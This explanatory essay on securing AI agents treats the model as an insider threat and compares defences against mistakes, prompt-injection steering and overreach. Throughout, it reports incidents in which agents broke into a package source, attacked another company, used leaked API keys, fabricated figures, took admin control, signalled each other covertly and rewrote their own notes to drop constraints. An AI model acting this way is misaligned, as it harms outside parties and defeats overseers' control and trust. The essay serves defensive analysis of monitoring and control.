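Agents have done things like those in the last column. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they broke into a shared system, a package source, and used flaws in it to reach the internet. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model whose task was only to find earnings figures. The model searched for exposed API keys (passwords that programs use) and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

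### Defences for all three assumptions

In this table, "yes" means that the assumption would justify the defence by itself.

| Defence | Error | Steering | Overreach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes changes but can't approve them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waiting for a reviewer |
| A separate program holds the deployment key | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent can't repair an urgent fault alone |
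| The package source offers only approved components | Yes | Yes | Yes | New components need approval |
| The agent runs without internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can't look up documentation online |
| The agent can't edit the logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Storage, and time to read them |
| Staff can quickly restore the previous version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extra engineering |
| The agent loses permissions after reading outside text | No | Yes | No | It can't act on customers' bug reports |
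| A monitor looks for attempts to get around limits | No | Yes | Yes | Computing power and false alarms |
| The agent can't read some of the tests | No | No | Yes | It learns less from its failures |
| The agent can report that a task is impossible | No | No | Yes | It may give up too soon |
| Staff try the agent on impossible tasks | No | No | Yes | Staff time |

The company would want the top six defences even if it expected only mistakes. For example, the program that holds the deployment key could release only versions that a named employee had approved. This would stop the agent from accidentally releasing a broken version, and also from releasing an attacker's code or its own unapproved fix. So even a company that agreed with everything Pope wrote should take the key away from its agent.

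The assumptions matter more for how strong each defence has to be. To prevent mistakes, the company can configure the package store to refuse unapproved components. That probably wouldn't have stopped the agents at OpenAI, because they exploited flaws in the store's own software. After OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, agents also left messages for one another in folder names, which nobody had intended for communication. If the shop's agent might behave like this, the company should cut the package store off from the internet and have staff load components into it.

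A skilled outsider who took control of the agent could make it attack the store, which is another reason for this precaution. A company that had prepared for the worst prompt injection would already have most of the limits it needs against overreach.

### Defences that only overreach calls for

An outsider can steer the agent only by getting it to read something. If the agent read only what the company's own staff had written, the company might reasonably worry less about steering and let the agent keep more of its permissions. Limiting what the agent reads would not protect against overreach, which a difficult task alone can cause. The company would also have to watch for the two problems at different times, because steering is most likely just after the agent has read a stranger's text, while overreach is most likely when the agent has been stuck for a while.

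OpenAI found a clear example in its training records. It had told an agent to publish a post on a test website and set the post's "updated" time to noon on 22 April 2025, which the website offered no way to do. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The training process rewarded it for this. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

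The easiest precaution is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. The shop could tell it to report impossible tasks, and could make sure that somebody reads the reports. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop, but it might help, because the few agents that considered alerting a human in July saw no easy way to do it.

The company could also keep some of its tests where the agent can't read them. A fix that works should pass these tests, but one that only satisfies the visible tests probably won't. Hidden tests would add little protection against honest mistakes, which visible tests catch about as well. They would also add little against an outsider, who can add a secret way into the shop while leaving all its features working.

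Finally, staff could give the agent an impossible task and leave a forbidden route open, such as a fake deployment key in the repository. The key would grant no access, but using it would raise an alarm. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A fake key can stay in place during normal work, when it may also catch an agent that an outsider has steered.

### What the precautions cost

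Human review would probably take more of the shop's time than any other defence. If the agent proposes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read, reviewing them all takes ten hours. Reviewing only the five that affect payments, logins or the release process takes 75 minutes. A company that expects only mistakes might let the agent identify those changes. If it expects overreach, it should have a separate program check which files have changed, because the agent could describe a risky change as harmless to avoid waiting for review.

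Monitoring takes extra computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. At that rate, a shop that spent £10,000 a month running its agent would spend another £2,000 monitoring it. But the estimate is for OpenAI's own training and tests, and the company says the amount varies substantially between them.

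OpenAI also lost time. In August 2026 it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until they met the new requirements. After an agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

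Such costs make sense for a company whose models can break into other companies. The shop can get much of its protection from the release program alone. If it can't spare anyone to approve releases, it would do better to use an agent that only suggests fixes.

### Which security concepts still work

| Concept | With an AI model | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Carries over | The agent can propose a release but not make one |
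| Isolation | Carries over | The agent's environment is sealed, and so is the package source |
| Logs out of the component's reach | Carries over | The software around the agent records its commands |
| Identity | Needs altering | Each run has its own temporary credentials |
| Approval by two parties | Needs altering | Two copies of one model count as one party |
| Insider screening | Needs altering | Staff repeat the trials for each new version |
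| Testing | Needs altering | Some tests work even if the agent recognises them |
| Deterrence by punishment | Loses its footing | The company relies on limits and monitoring |

The principle of isolation still applies when the model is the threat, but isolation can't be relied on to be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She said agents would be much more capable in six months and, if they still had the same motivations, would try their hardest to find holes.

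Logs have to come from outside the agent, because its own notes may be unreliable. ITPro describes an unreleased OpenAI model that edited the summaries it used to continue its work, so that it would "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

*Identity* is harder to apply to AI agents. An account normally identifies one person, but OpenAI deliberately had many of its research agents share a single credential for the package source. They could therefore leave notes for one another there without breaking in. A shared credential also doesn't show which agent used it. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

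Suppose the shop runs 200 copies of its agent and gives each one its own credentials, which expire when its task ends. Staff could then trace a bad release to one copy and cancel its access. But if the model tends to overstep, the other 199 copies have the same tendency. The shop therefore needs to record both the copy and the model version, and be able to block either. For the same reason, a second copy's approval is a much weaker check than a second person's.

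*Screening* changes because a model has no employment history or debts to investigate. But a company can put a model through the same situation a thousand times and erase its memory after each, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. If 1,000 trials produced no violation, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate in such trials was below about 0.3 per cent. With 10,000 similar tasks a month, that would still allow up to about 30 violations a month. The result would apply only to that version of the model with those tools and instructions, so staff would have to repeat the trials whenever any of these changed.

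This reasoning assumes that the agent behaves the same in trials as at work, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, suggests a partial solution, in which testers "pretend to be an agent" and see whether the monitors catch them. In the shop, an employee with only the agent's permissions could try to release unapproved code. The result would show whether the release program works, even if the model can recognise tests. However, the employee might be slower or less inventive than the model.

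OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models for this kind of exercise. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), they try to reach the internet, escape their environments and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. These models have the necessary skill, but the original problem returns because a model that recognised the exercise might not try its hardest. The framework's "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past deliberately weakened controls, have the same problem. A model's failure gives some assurance that the real controls will hold, provided the model was trying.

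Deterrence carries over least well from users to models. Punishment deters people who expect it and want to avoid it. The *Preparedness Framework* uses this against malicious users, with bans, identity checks and channels to law enforcement. Its separate list for misaligned models includes training, monitoring, human approval and restricted access, but no comparable deterrent. The shop could shut its agent down after a violation, but this would only stop further harm, since the other copies wouldn't learn from it. Warning the agent that it will fail if it's caught could make matters worse, since OpenAI's agents responded to a similar belief by trying to fool the scorer.

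Punishment can still deter the people around the agent, including the stranger who writes the bug report.

### How institutions describe the model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the model itself as a security risk. It names three kinds of risk from putting a machine-learning model inside an agent. Two involve an attacker, who either feeds the model harmful data or plants a backdoor. The third is that "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity", the three things that computer security traditionally protects. NIST's examples are models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. Lin and colleagues would class both as safety problems, because nobody intends them.

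The document requests advice and imposes no rules. NIST asked, among other things, whether existing security practices might be inappropriate for agents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, replied that threats to agents "differ in kind from traditional software threats". OpenAI sounds more conservative in its August report on the Hugging Face incident. It concluded that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". These views are compatible. An agent that looks for its own way round a rule is a new kind of threat to a package source, but restricting what the agent can reach is still a good response.

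OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released a top ten list of risks for AI agents in December 2025. The entry on goal hijacking is the most relevant to steering and covers hidden prompts that make an assistant steal data. The tenth entry is "Rogue Agents", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as "Compromised or misaligned agents act maliciously while appearing legitimate." This entry combines compromise and misalignment, which NIST treats as separate causes. Grouping them is convenient when someone has to stop an agent quickly, but less useful for deciding what to fix, since filtering outside text does nothing about misalignment. The word "maliciously" also fits an agent with hostile goals better than one that oversteps to finish a repair.

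OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate lists of safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models, but the second list covers any model that could do severe harm on its own, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for either list. This criticism is fair because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

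OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with a California law and with the European Union's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation, which are risks that come mainly from a model's users. Here too, the list includes a risk that may come from the model: loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system.

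The August report on Hugging Face draws lessons for both security and alignment from the same events. On security, it advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks "require continuous human direction", and predicts that criminals will use groups of agents too. It recommends several independent controls for each security objective, so agents would have to defeat all of them. On alignment, it recommends training that discourages cheating and prepares agents for messages from unverified sources. OpenAI also changed how it handles incidents, because agents' behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

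By November, OpenAI had publicly said that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore relies heavily on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model. Once employees or customers use the model for practical work, it needs wider access, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Pope's concern with good values thus becomes more important as the model gets wider access, which is also when a failure to instil those values in training can do the most damage.

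Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) go furthest in treating the model as a threat. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a June memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, they urge the US government to treat models in sensitive posts as potential insider risks. They report that the Department of War has put models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. But most official definitions of an insider refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the rules for detecting insiders may not cover AI models.

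The memorandum recommends testing models adversarially for the particular job they will do, monitoring them continuously, and maintaining controls that would prevent harm even if a model evaded both. It also recommends deciding in advance which behaviour should lead to a model losing its access. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that misbehave in staged tests won't necessarily do so in use. Their claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people is less convincing, because a model, unlike a clerk who sells secrets, can have 200 copies with the same inclination and can't be sent to prison.

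### Who is to blame when the insider is a tool?

People normally blame an insider for what she does with her access. If the shop's agent releases broken code and the company calls the agent a rogue insider, people may focus less on the manager who gave it a key it didn't need. The company might also buy a monitoring product when it should have changed the agent's permissions.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack on Hugging Face gives this objection some support. The company gave its agents a shared credential and unintentionally set them tasks they couldn't complete. It also let a test continue after a security alert. In its report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but several of those events resulted from its own decisions. It does acknowledge that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

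The definition Pistillo and colleagues use gives them a good reply. The US government's National Insider Threat Task Force defines the threat as an insider's using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. An employee who loses a laptop can fit this definition without meaning any harm, and so can a model that makes a mistake. An insider programme is also meant to make the organisation responsible for deciding who gets access, watching how they use it and withdrawing it when necessary. A bank that knows cashiers sometimes steal, but lets one open the vault alone, can't blame the whole loss on the cashier. Similarly, once the shop has listed its agent as a threat, it can hardly claim it had no reason to restrict the deployment key.

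The authorities still treat the company, not the agents, as answerable for the incident. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more details about it, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

The difference between a model and a human insider also strengthens the case for holding people responsible. A court can punish both a dishonest clerk and the employer who failed to supervise her, but it can't punish a model, so the clerk's share of the responsibility has to go to the people who built the model or put it to work. The shop therefore has to ask who gave the agent its permissions, who ignored its warnings, and whether the developer trained it in a way that rewarded overstepping. The shop can change the permissions itself, but it would need the developer's records to learn about the training.
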